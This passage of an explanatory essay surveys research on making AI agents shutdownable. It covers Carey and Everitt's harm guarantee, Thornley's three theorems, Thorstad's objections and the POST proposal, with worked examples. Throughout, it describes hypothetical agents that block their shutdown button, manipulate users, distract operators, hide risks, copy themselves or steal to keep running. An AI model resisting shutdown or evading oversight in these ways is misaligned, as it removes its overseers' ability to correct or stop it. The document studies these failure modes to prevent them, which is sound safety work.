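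- **Obedience:** the agent is certain to shut down if the person asks, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The do-operator extends this to requests that the person would never normally make.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect to do worse if the agent carries on. They may also ask when they don't need to.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

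Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. To see why, sort the situations the person might be in by what they know. Wherever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant person asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies, so the result is the same as under shutdown. Everywhere else, the result is at least as good. Averaging over all situations gives

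E[U] ≥ E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0

The first inequality guarantees that the person does no worse than under shutdown, and it requires only obedience and vigilance. The second inequality is caution. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. Suppose the agent takes over a power grid, so that letting it carry on is worth −3 to the person and shutting it down is worth −5. A vigilant person needn't ask for shutdown, because shutdown would be worse, but the agent has still harmed them.

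Obedience and vigilance also protect people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both properties if and only if the person would do no worse than under shutdown after any change to their utility function that didn't make them less vigilant.

Maximizing the person's utility doesn't provide this protection. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, a conversation is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user, and stopping it is worth 0. One chatbot respects and obeys the user. Another manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both stop exactly the bad conversations, so both are worth 1/2, and a utility maximizer has no reason to prefer the obedient one. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would be worth −1, which is worse than shutdown.

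### Why a guarantee against harm asks for less

As with the simple test of benefit, an agent that always shuts down can satisfy all three conditions. It obeys, the person never needs to ask for anything, and the person does as well as under shutdown. The guarantee therefore sets a minimum that many policies can meet. When shutdown is an option, any policy that truly maximizes the person's utility does at least as well as shutdown, but a policy can do that and still be far from the maximum. For example, in the Off-Switch Game with a person who never errs, switching off at once meets the minimum with a value of 0, although deferring is worth 6.

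Because the minimum is so weak, it does not formally conflict with shutdownability. A conflict would require every shutdownable agent to fall below the minimum, but an agent that always shuts down always meets it. Requiring the agent to maximize the benefit does conflict with shutdownability whenever the best policy interferes with shutdown.

The two standards disagree when the person's error rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the person errs by following misleading evidence about the action. At an error rate of 0.5, they still meet the vigilance condition because they allow the action only when its expected value is positive given what they know, though they sometimes stop it unnecessarily. A robot that defers to the person is worth 1 and satisfies all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions. A robot that maximizes the person's utility must bypass the person to get 2.

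To get useful work from the agent, Carey and Everitt add back an objective, a chosen utility function that their algorithm maximizes over only the policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. This resembles the reading of the 2015 list in which the normal utility function ranks only the options that the other requirements allow. If the chosen function is the person's utility, the robot defers at an error rate of 0.5 and accepts the loss of 1 unit.

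The algorithm is hard to apply because vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximize it, and would need shutdown instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require fully knowing the person's values, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, or penalizing actions with large or irreversible effects. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, since their theorem requires the person to be vigilant with probability 1.

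## 2024: "pursue goals competently" and Thornley's three theorems

Most of the definitions so far tie usefulness to a formula, such as expected U_N in the 2015 requirement or the expected utility of a person. Thornley requires only informally that the agent be shutdownable and "otherwise pursue goals competently". This wording does not specify whose goals the agent should pursue or what level of performance counts as competent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* is equally loose in requiring agents to pursue their objectives "effectively".

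In his three theorems, Thornley derives an agent's behaviour around the shutdown button from formal conditions that don't include competence. He uses competence informally, as a reason to expect that an agent will meet some of these conditions. He argues that an agent couldn't do its job properly if it couldn't tell a good result from a slightly better one, or if it were too short-sighted to wait for a larger gain.

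### Preferences without a utility function

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley assumes less about the agent, whose preferences between lotteries needn't fit any utility function. The agent never chooses an action if it strictly prefers another available one. The model describes an agent after training, so it contains no reward function.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It can be indifferent, regarding each option as at least as good as the other, or it can have a preferential gap, regarding neither as at least as good as the other. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a dollar to its salary, but someone with a preferential gap between a career in law and a career in music may still have no preference after the law firm adds the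 dollar.

### The First Theorem: acting on a preference about the button

The First Theorem concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, and not what would happen after a press or without one. The running example becomes such a state if blocking the button no longer uses up 0.5 units.

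The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it tried to do to the button.
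- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent regards X as at least as good as Y, and Y as at least as good as Z, it regards X as at least as good as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

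The third condition only rules out caring about the attempt itself, so the agent can still care a great deal about whether the button ends up pressed.

An agent that meets all six conditions reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one.

In the proof, the outcomes after a press differ only in what the agent tried to do to the button, so the agent is indifferent between them by the third and fourth conditions. The same holds for the outcomes without a press. By transitivity, if the agent prefers no press after one of the three actions, it does so after all of them. By Backward Induction, it treats each action as a mixture of the two outcomes, and by Better Chances it prefers the mixture that gives the better outcome the highest probability, which is the one it gets by trying to prevent the press.

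In the running example without the loss of 0.5 units, an agent that prefers 4 units without early shutdown to 2 units with it will block the button, because blocking raises the chance of the better outcome from 50% to 90%. Better Chances depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes, not on how much better it thinks one is, so the theorem covers more agents than the 2015 theorems do.

Thornley chose the fourth condition because it is weaker than Independence, a central axiom of expected utility theory. In the comments under *The shutdown problem three theorems*, the forum version of the paper, he wrote that he had since become convinced that the difference isn't significant, because nearly every seriously defended decision theory that violates Independence also violates his condition.

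Another commenter there objected to the whole framing because a competent agent routinely lowers the chance of a press by working so well that nobody wants to stop it. An agent that had to keep this chance constant might do something terrible, such as replacing its unpredictable operators with a random number generator. Thornley agreed that agents shouldn't keep the probability constant in general. The First Theorem covers only states in which the agent can change nothing except this probability, so it doesn't apply when the agent lowers the probability by doing good work.

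### The Second Theorem: telling results apart

The First Theorem doesn't apply if the agent has no preference between the button being pressed and not being pressed. An agent might therefore be safe if it lacked such preferences in every situation it met. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack them. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps.

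According to the theorem, if the agent lacks a preference between two lotteries X and Y, then it also prefers anything better than X over Y, and it prefers Y over anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. This is because Completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and Transitivity then requires it to rank both the same way against any third lottery.

Suppose the agent in the running example is indifferent between 2 units with early shutdown and 4 units without. If the output before early shutdown rises to 2.1 units, the agent prefers early shutdown and has a reason to cause it. If that output falls to 1.9, the agent has a reason to prevent early shutdown. It is indifferent only at exactly 2 units, much as the constant *c* in 2015 balanced the two cases only at 4.

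Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Each of its trajectories is either short or long and yields between 0 and 5 facts. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent always prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, because the agent ranks the long ones strictly. So at most 6 pairs can tie, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

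More ties are possible if the agent is less discriminating. In the table, the agent sorts the results into equal groups and doesn't care about differences within a group.

| Results the agent distinguishes | Most pairs that can tie | Pairs with a preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 | 0 |
| 0–2 or 3–5 facts | 18 | 18 |
| 0–1, 2–3 or 4–5 facts | 12 | 24 |
| Every number of facts | 6 | 30 |

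The First Theorem doesn't apply to the agent in the top row, but that agent is useless because it has no preference between finding no facts and finding five. The agent in the second row would find three facts and have no reason to look for a fourth. The argument first relies on competence here. As a reasonable minimum, Thornley requires a useful agent to have many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and to prefer more facts "by and large". The pattern doesn't have to be as neat as in his example.

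The figure of 30 out of 36 counts pairs of possible outcomes. It is not the share of real situations in which the agent will interfere, because the theorem gives no information about how often each pair comes up. The theorem does suggest that ties will be rare unless something arranges them. In a comment on the forum post *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley compares the theorem with the post's claim that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent implies incomplete preferences.

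A critic commenting on *The shutdown problem three theorems* called the Second Theorem easy and already well known, since it amounts to saying that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can treat equally good options as the same. Thornley replied that the detail helps in the search for solutions, and that thinking about such results first led him to consider incomplete preferences. The criticism seems fair about the theorem's mathematical novelty, but it doesn't affect the argument.

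### The Third Theorem: giving something up in advance

Influencing a button usually takes time, energy or computing power, as it did when blocking used up 0.5 units. The First Theorem leaves this out, but the Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to influence the button.

The agent now has a utility at each step, which is Thornley's term for a number measuring how far it achieves its goals at that step. The theorem again requires Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also requires Pareto Indifference, which means the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if their utilities match at every step and the button is pressed at the same step in both.

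The last condition is patience. Suppose an agent can get 10 units now and 10 later. A patient agent might prefer 6 now and 18 later. It might also prefer the original 10 and 10 to 14 now and 2 later. In general, the agent gives up an amount *e* now in return for *ke* later, and refuses an extra *e* now if it would lose *le* later. The smaller *k* and *l* are, the more patient the agent is.

In a fourth trajectory, the agent gets 10 units and someone then shuts it down. Completeness requires the agent to rank this trajectory below "10 now, 10 later", above it, or exactly level with it.

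- If the agent ranks it below or level, it prefers 6 now and 18 later to 10 now and shutdown. It would give up 4 units now to carry on.
- If the agent ranks it above or level, it prefers 10 now and shutdown to 14 now and 2 later. It would give up 4 units now to be shut down.

That is the whole proof apart from the general notation. A patient agent would give up something at an earlier step to avoid or cause a later shutdown.

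In the fact-finding example, suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it considers shutting down after a step with no facts as good as shutting down right away. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first step and shutting down before the second. It would use everything that could have gone toward finding those 50 facts to keep itself running.

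The theorem compares trajectories and includes no act of interference. It shows which sacrifices the agent would accept if they led to the right trajectory, so Thornley writes that the result "suggests" a willingness to use resources to influence the button. The sacrifice also brings a better continuation, with 18 units later instead of 10, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would give up 4 units just to keep the original 10. The critic who thought the Second Theorem obvious also thought that the Third adds little to a one-sentence argument: an agent that ever gives up something early for a later gain will see staying on as a gain or a loss, and will use resources to secure or avoid it.

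### Patience against shutdownability

A more patient agent will give up more now for the same later gain. Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent both more useful and less shutdownable.

We can calculate this trade-off in the running example by dividing the job into two steps. The agent produces 2 units at the first step, or 1.5 if it blocks the button. It produces the other 2 at the second step if no one has shut it down. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to output at the second step. Leaving the button alone is worth 2 + γ, and blocking it is worth 1.5 + 1.8γ. If the job is worth 20 units in total, the values are 2 + 9γ and 1.5 + 16.2γ.

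| Weight γ | Leave, 4-unit job | Block, 4-unit job | Leave, 20-unit job | Block, 20-unit job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 | 11 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.59 | 2.45 | 2.31 |

An agent that halves the value of later output leaves its shutdown button alone in the 4-unit job but blocks it in the 20-unit job. To make it leave the button alone in both, the designers would have to reduce γ to about 0.07 or less. At 0.05, the agent would choose 1 unit now over 19 units at the next step, making it useless for work that needs preparation.

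Thornley still calls impatience a promising avenue, because developers could train for it by giving smaller rewards for later results. A completely impatient agent would be useless because it considers only one step, which lasts only as long as one action, and he expects it to look as if it were "flailing wildly". The designers would need an agent that looks far enough ahead to do its work, and they would have to ensure that interference always causes a larger loss than that agent would accept. In the running example, the loss needed to keep a fully patient agent from blocking shutdown rises from 0.8 units in the 4-unit job to 7.2 in the 20-unit job.

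### Which conditions a competent agent has to meet

The theorems' conditions have different kinds of support.

| Condition | Theorem | Why expect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward Induction | First | Competence: the agent must think one step ahead |
| Many preferences between same-length trajectories | Used to apply the Second | Competence: the agent must tell better results from worse |
| Patience | Third | Competence: the agent must sometimes wait for a larger gain |
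| Better Chances | First | General rule, and hard to act sensibly without |
| Transitivity | All three | General rule of rational choice |
| Option Set Independence | All three | General rule of rational choice |
| Completeness | Second and Third | General rule of rational choice |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | General rule of rational choice |
| Pareto Indifference | Third | Modelling assumption about what the agent cares about |
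| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Assumption about what the agent cares about |

Thorstad notes that philosophers and economists have challenged the general rules of Backward Induction, Transitivity, Independence and Option Set Independence, but his own objection doesn't rely on those challenges.

The Second and Third Theorems rely on two competence conditions, both of which compare trajectories of the same length. For example, an agent might find 5 facts rather than 4 in the same time, or 101 facts later rather than 50 now. Neither condition requires the agent to rank long trajectories against short ones. Completeness does, because it requires the agent to rank every shutdown against every other outcome. The argument from competence to interference therefore depends on Completeness, which Thornley never derives from competence. An agent without Completeness could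 make fine distinctions and wait patiently when comparing trajectories of any given length, and neither theorem would apply to it.

Designers also don't have to give an agent a patient goal to make it competent. The transformed agent in *Corrigibility Transformation* is completely impatient, judged by its own reward, but it does its job as well as a patient agent would until the first request.

Utility indifference tests the word "often" because the 2015 agent can be as discriminating and patient as U_N makes it, yet it never gives anything up just to change the chance that the button is pressed. Thornley says that such agents violate Option Set Independence, and he gave an example in the comments under *The shutdown problem three theorems*. Option A avoids shutdown and yields 1, option B is immediate shutdown, and option C avoids shutdown and yields 2. When only A and B are available, the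 correction makes them equally good. When C is also available, the correction makes B as good as C, so the agent prefers B to A.

A commenter doubted this, arguing that the 2015 agent chooses its first action like an ordinary expected utility maximizer with a strange belief about the button, and that ordinary maximizers satisfy Option Set Independence. Who is right probably depends on when the programmers calculate the correction. If they recalculate it whenever the agent's prospects change, for instance when a job worth 4 units turns out to be worth 20, the value of shutdown changes with the available options and Thornley is right. If they fix it in advance for each first action, the agent has a single utility function and the commenter is right. The agent then meets every condition of the Second Theorem but still has no reason to change the chance that the button is pressed, because the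 outcomes it has to choose between always tie.

The First Theorem shows that an agent of a certain kind will interfere with its shutdown button whenever it has a preference about the press and can act on it without giving anything up. The Second shows that the agent has such preferences in many of its possible comparisons, and the Third shows that in some cases it would give something up to act on them. The theorems therefore don't show that every useful agent will interfere with its button. Thornley concludes that these agents will "often" try to prevent or cause the press, which depends on a judgement about which situations an agent will actually face.

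### An agent that prefers to stop once someone asks

Thorstad accepts the proof of the First Theorem but thinks it describes the wrong preferences. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat the thing than not. Once its owner tells it to drop the thing, the dog would rather drop it, and does. The first preference is unconditional, and the second is conditional on the request. In a shutdown-influencing state, no one has asked for anything, so the theorem covers only the agent's unconditional preferences.

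Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

A request to stop can change the agent's beliefs, as in the Off-Switch Game, because it is evidence of danger. Suppose that finishing the job in the running example is worth 4 if all goes well and −20 if it causes serious harm, while stopping early is worth 2. The agent prefers to stop as soon as it thinks the probability of harm is above 1 in 12. The agent can still be indifferent to attempts at manipulation, and the First Theorem still applies, but the theorem now implies that the agent will try to cause shutdown.

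A request to stop also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent between helping the person who made the request and resisting them, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it.

Both replies help most after people have asked the agent to shut down. Thornley's rule against preventing presses of the shutdown button also covers the time before, when the agent could keep people from asking at all. An agent could rank carrying on without a request first, obeying a request second and defying one last. It would never defy a request, but it would benefit from distracting its operators or hiding whatever might worry them. Disliking disobedience alone gives the agent no reason to avoid this, but valuing the request as information does,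 within the limits that Neth describes.

The belief-updating agent also breaks the rule against causing the shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad removes that rule from his version of the problem because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This is reasonable in the cases he has in mind, but it would be less so for an ordinary agent that finds shutdown attractive and does damage to get it.

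### Can training supply an aversion to interference?

Developers could try to make Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation false by training agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley calls this a natural idea and doesn't claim that the condition holds for every agent. He argues that no one could be confident that training had made the condition fail in the right way.

Suppose developers put an agent where it can block someone's access to the shutdown button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough rounds, it always lets the person through. It may have learned to avoid interference in general, or only to avoid blocking access. In the second case, it could still mislead people about its behaviour, threaten them, get another agent to block the button, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. The developers could train against each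 of these, but there is no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, and no one can yet inspect an AI system well enough to tell a general aversion from a collection of specific ones. A patient agent may also spend considerable resources finding a method that its training didn't cover.

The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose training makes the agent treat blocking the button as a loss of 5 units. In the 4-unit job, blocking is then worth −1.7 and leaving the button alone is worth 3, so the aversion looks more than strong enough. In the 20-unit job, blocking is worth 12.7 and leaving the button alone is worth 11, so the agent would block it. If all the training tasks were small, the developers would learn that the aversion was too weak only in deployment.

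Thorstad answers that no one needs to train this aversion unless agents are already disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop. Thornley does not rely on the agent's general goodwill because he thinks it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of that and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His dog, he writes, often disobeys him, "but he will not eat me". He thinks anyone who expects worse of AI systems should state and defend the assumption that the systems will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

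Thorstad and Thornley disagree partly about where the burden of proof lies. Thorstad wants evidence that shutdown will be difficult before he accepts that as a premise in an argument about existential risk. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave its button alone, and he can't have it if the agent might have even a narrow or weak aversion. Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who cites the First Theorem as proof that AI systems will resist requests to stop. But it gives developers no way to check that a particular system respects such requests, which they would need to do before relying on that system.

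In a similar exchange under *The shutdown problem three theorems*, a commenter proposed making instruction-following the agent's main goal. Obeying an instruction to shut down would then be part of doing the job competently. Thornley agreed that an agent successfully trained this way would be shutdownable. He thought the hard part was ensuring that the agent has this goal, since current systems can understand instructions without having following them as their final aim.

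Thornley concludes that a trained aversion can be at most part of a solution. In a quick look at the other conditions, he finds none that an agent could clearly lack while staying both useful and shutdownable. He later developed a proposal that gives up one of them, Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

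## 2024 to 2026: usefulness judged separately for each trajectory length

Under POST, short for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, which allows it to be useful. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, which is supposed to keep it from caring about when shutdown comes. Thornley leaves the content of the same-length preferences almost entirely open, so one such agent might prefer more paperclips and another more money in its user's bank account.

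He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. This may not be the ordinary meaning of the word, but it covers what matters for shutdown and describes behaviour that developers can train. They need an agent that chooses at random between a short trajectory and a long one, but reliably between two of the same length.

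With complete preferences, the fact-finding agent from the last section could be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs that match a short trajectory with a long one. Under POST, it lacks a preference in all 36, yet it still ranks all 15 pairs of short trajectories and all 15 pairs of long ones. For example, it prefers 5 facts to 0 in a long trajectory but has no preference between either of those outcomes and 3 facts in a short trajectory, a pattern that Completeness and Transitivity together rule out.

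The Second and Third Theorems don't apply to the agent because its preferences don't satisfy Completeness. The First Theorem doesn't predict interference either, because under POST the agent has no preference about the button press when the two outcomes differ in length. But this doesn't make the agent safe, since an agent that chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths might also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it.

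### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley replies that a deployed agent always chooses between lotteries that each leave some chance of every trajectory length, never between a certain short trajectory and a certain long one. In the running example, early shutdown remains possible whether or not the agent blocks the button. He calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ.

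He expects every choice a competent agent makes to be of this kind. If an agent gave some trajectory length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

The next step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers could train this directly, but it also follows from POST and three further conditions:

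- Negative Dominance: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases, where one option is very likely to turn out better and can't turn out worse.

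If two lotteries have no trajectory length in common, an agent that satisfies POST doesn't prefer any trajectory of one to any trajectory of the other, so by Negative Dominance it can't prefer one lottery to the other. Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to handle. Thornley's proof uses six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely states occurs. Each entry gives the dollars earned and the trajectory length.

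| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

Option A gives a better result than B in the first two states, and the agent has no preference between their results in the third. If a two-thirds chance of a better result is enough for a preference, the agent prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, so its preferences form a cycle. An agent that satisfies all the conditions therefore can't have any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. With more states, the same construction produces a cycle for any threshold short of certainty.

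### Neutrality

The next condition concerns competence. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a customer spins a wheel to decide which free flavour they get. The customer has no preference among the flavours. For a dollar, the person at the counter will bias the wheel towards one of them. The customer should keep the dollar, because paying would only change the odds among flavours they don't rank.

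The general rule is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, and Thornley expects agents to learn it through ordinary training. For example, if a coffee-fetching agent bribes the barista for a better chance of getting the right-hand cup of two identical ones, it wastes its user's money, so its developers would train it to stop.

A POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. It therefore satisfies Neutrality, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. More precisely, suppose two lotteries, X and Y, have the same possible trajectory lengths. If the agent prefers X to Y given at least one of those lengths, and likes X at least as much as Y given each of the others, it reliably chooses X.

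In the running example, blocking the button loses half a unit at either length, so the agent leaves it alone. The better chance of avoiding early shutdown no longer counts in favour of blocking. Some experimental evidence supports the step from random choice to Neutrality. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) found that, in unfamiliar tests, agents trained to choose at random between lengths were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence the time of shutdown.

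Neutrality protects the shutdown button only if interfering with it uses up something the agent could have used for its goals. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because interfering takes time, energy or computing power. If it used up nothing, interfering would be just as good as leaving the button alone given each length, and Neutrality wouldn't rule it out. An agent could also block its button by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of it because the site is convenient. To deal with such accidents, he proposes having several separate ways to shut the agent down.

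### Neutrality+

Neutrality applies only when one option is at least as good as the other at every length. Suppose an agent has two plans, neither of which affects the chance of early shutdown. Plan A yields 0 units if shutdown comes early and 5 if it doesn't, while Plan B yields 3 if shutdown comes early and 4 if it doesn't. Plan B is better only if shutdown comes early, so Neutrality doesn't apply. Many practical decisions have this form, and an agent that made all of them at random wouldn't be very useful.

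Neutrality+ settles them by addition. Write u(X | *l*) for the expected utility of lottery X given that the trajectory has length *l*. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | *l*) > Σ u(Y | *l*)

Each sum runs over the lengths that the two lotteries make possible. An expected utility maximizer would instead multiply each term by the probability of that length given the choice:

EU(X) = Σ p(*l* | X) × u(X | *l*)

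Blocking the button raises expected output only by changing p(*l* | X), the probability of trajectory length *l* given option X, and Neutrality+ leaves that probability out. Under Neutrality+, leaving the button alone scores 2 + 4 = 6, and blocking it scores 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. Plan A scores 5 and plan B scores 7.

These sums make sense only if a unit of utility counts for the same amount at both lengths. POST doesn't ensure this, because it gives the agent no way to compare a short trajectory with a long one directly. Thornley puts the two lengths on a common scale with a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The method uses two lotteries, each with equal chances of a short and a long trajectory. Early adds $1 to the user's account if the trajectory is short and nothing if it is long. Late adds nothing if it is short and $1 if it is long. These are same-length lotteries, so the agent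 can compare them. If developers train the agent to be indifferent between Early and Late, an extra dollar counts equally at both lengths.

Random choice between the two isn't enough to show indifference, since it could also come from a preferential gap. Developers must also train the agent to choose Early reliably when it adds $2 instead of $1, and to choose either option reliably after any other improvement to that option.

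The proof of Neutrality+ combines this scale with Neutrality and Transitivity. For plans A and B it goes as follows:

1. Take a lottery with equal chances of a short trajectory worth 2 and a long one worth 4. Plan B is better than this lottery given early shutdown and equally good otherwise, so by Neutrality the agent prefers B.
2. Now move one unit from the short trajectory to the long one, which makes them worth 1 and 5. A unit counts equally at both lengths, so the agent is indifferent between the old lottery and the new one.
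3. The new lottery is better than plan A given early shutdown (1 against 0) and equally good otherwise, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to A.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers plan B to plan A.

With more than two lengths, the second step may need many such exchanges. A version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, a condition of the First Theorem, ensures that the agent is indifferent between the whole lottery before and after an exchange between two lengths. Thornley applies the condition here only when the lotteries being exchanged have the same probability of each length.

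The names have changed somewhat since 2024, when he called a condition similar to Neutrality "Timestep Dominance". The July 2026 revision of the paper keeps the name Neutrality+ and summarizes it as maximizing expected utility while "ignoring the probability distribution over trajectory-lengths".

Neutrality+ ranks every pair of same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. If an agent faces only those choices in use, its preferences over its actual options are complete. The gaps in its preferences between different lengths still affect its behaviour indirectly. Developers instil them by offering choices between different lengths in training, and as a result the agent later ignores how likely each length is.

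### Ignoring shutdown and ignoring one's influence on it

An agent that acts as if shutdown could never occur considers only what each plan yields if it runs to the end, so it chooses plan A, with 5 units, over plan B, with 4. An agent with Neutrality+ and equal weights chooses plan B. Neither agent would give up output to avoid shutdown, but only the second considers what happens if it is shut down. Thornley counts this as an advantage over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents make long-term investments even when people will almost certainly stop them before the investments pay off.

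Unlike the utility-indifferent agent, the agent also saves its work, because saving scores 3 + 3.9 = 6.9 and not saving scores 6. With equal weights, Neutrality+ ranks all the options in that example in the same order as causal indifference, but its scores are twice as high.

The weights need not be equal. If developers fix the scales so that an extra $1 in a short trajectory counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as if the short trajectory were half as likely as the long one. Developers can make the agent act on any fixed set of probabilities this way, but it can't act as if its own choices changed those probabilities.

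How much this matters depends on the real chance of early shutdown:

| Chance of early shutdown | Expected output, plan A | Expected output, plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 3.99 |

An agent with equal weights chooses plan B in every row, so it loses 0.6 units on average when the real chance is 10%. An agent whose weights suit the bottom row chooses plan A in every row, so it loses 1 unit when the real chance is 50%.

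During training, developers set the weight an agent gives each trajectory length, but the chance of shutdown changes afterward. People may stop a system often in its first month and hardly ever after a year, or tell it in the morning that they will probably need its computer at noon. Neutrality+ gives the agent no reason to change its plans after such an announcement. Its advantage over Holtman's agent is a matter of degree, because an agent trained to give early shutdown little weight will also start a long project that people are about to cancel.

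Equal weights become less plausible as the number of possible lengths grows. An agent that might run for anywhere from 1 to 1,000 steps would plan as if it had an even chance of stopping by step 500. If there is no limit on the possible lengths, the weights have to shrink fast enough for the sums to stay finite.

### The case that such agents are useful

So far, "useful" has meant a high score under Neutrality+. Thornley also argues that these agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, because POST rules out very few goals. In practice, developers need to avoid only preferences for resisting shutdown for its own sake. He thinks at least one of the many permitted sets of preferences should make an agent do what people need.

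The agent can also invest. In his example, one action adds $1 to the user's account at the first step and nothing at the second, while another adds nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. The agent has a 1% chance of not reaching the second step. The first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests, as an ordinary maximizer would.

Thornley suggests imagining how you would live if you were certain that you could not change your chance of dying at any given moment. If that chance was small, you would still make plans and save for them. The agent behaves like such a person, but it can keep accurate beliefs about shutdown, as the utility-indifferent agent does.

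An agent that judges outcomes separately for each trajectory length still has reason to avoid damage, which would spoil the time it has left. Trajectory length counts the steps until a shutdown signal arrives, so a robot that a car disables at step 1 can still have a long trajectory in which it achieves nothing. Thornley describes a rubbish-collecting robot that expects shutdown at step 5. If it crosses in traffic, it has equal chances of getting 4 units or 0, for an average of 2. The robot waits instead, because it then loses only one step and gets 3 units for certain.

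In all these cases, the agent's choices have little or no effect on when shutdown comes. Usefulness judged separately for each trajectory length differs most from ordinary usefulness when those choices have a large effect.

### Recklessness and good reasons to run longer

Thornley gives an example of such a disagreement. An agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. It has a 99% chance of reaching that step if it earns the $1 legally and a 1% chance if it steals.

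| | Work | Steal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total given early shutdown | 1 | 2 |
| Total otherwise | 101 | 102 |
| Neutrality+ score | 102 | 104 |
| Real expected total | 100 | 3 |

The agent steals, and its user ends up with 3% of the expected money. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but replies that every approach short of perfect alignment produces some choices that people dislike, and that here they can at least stop the agent and then retrain it to care about theft. If stealing is worth 0 instead of 2 at the first step, working is better at both trajectory lengths.

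On this view, developers have to get only POST right on the first attempt, and can correct the agent's other preferences as often as they need to. That is an advantage over a design where the first mistake produces an agent that resists correction. It helps less if the agent does irreversible harm before anyone stops it.

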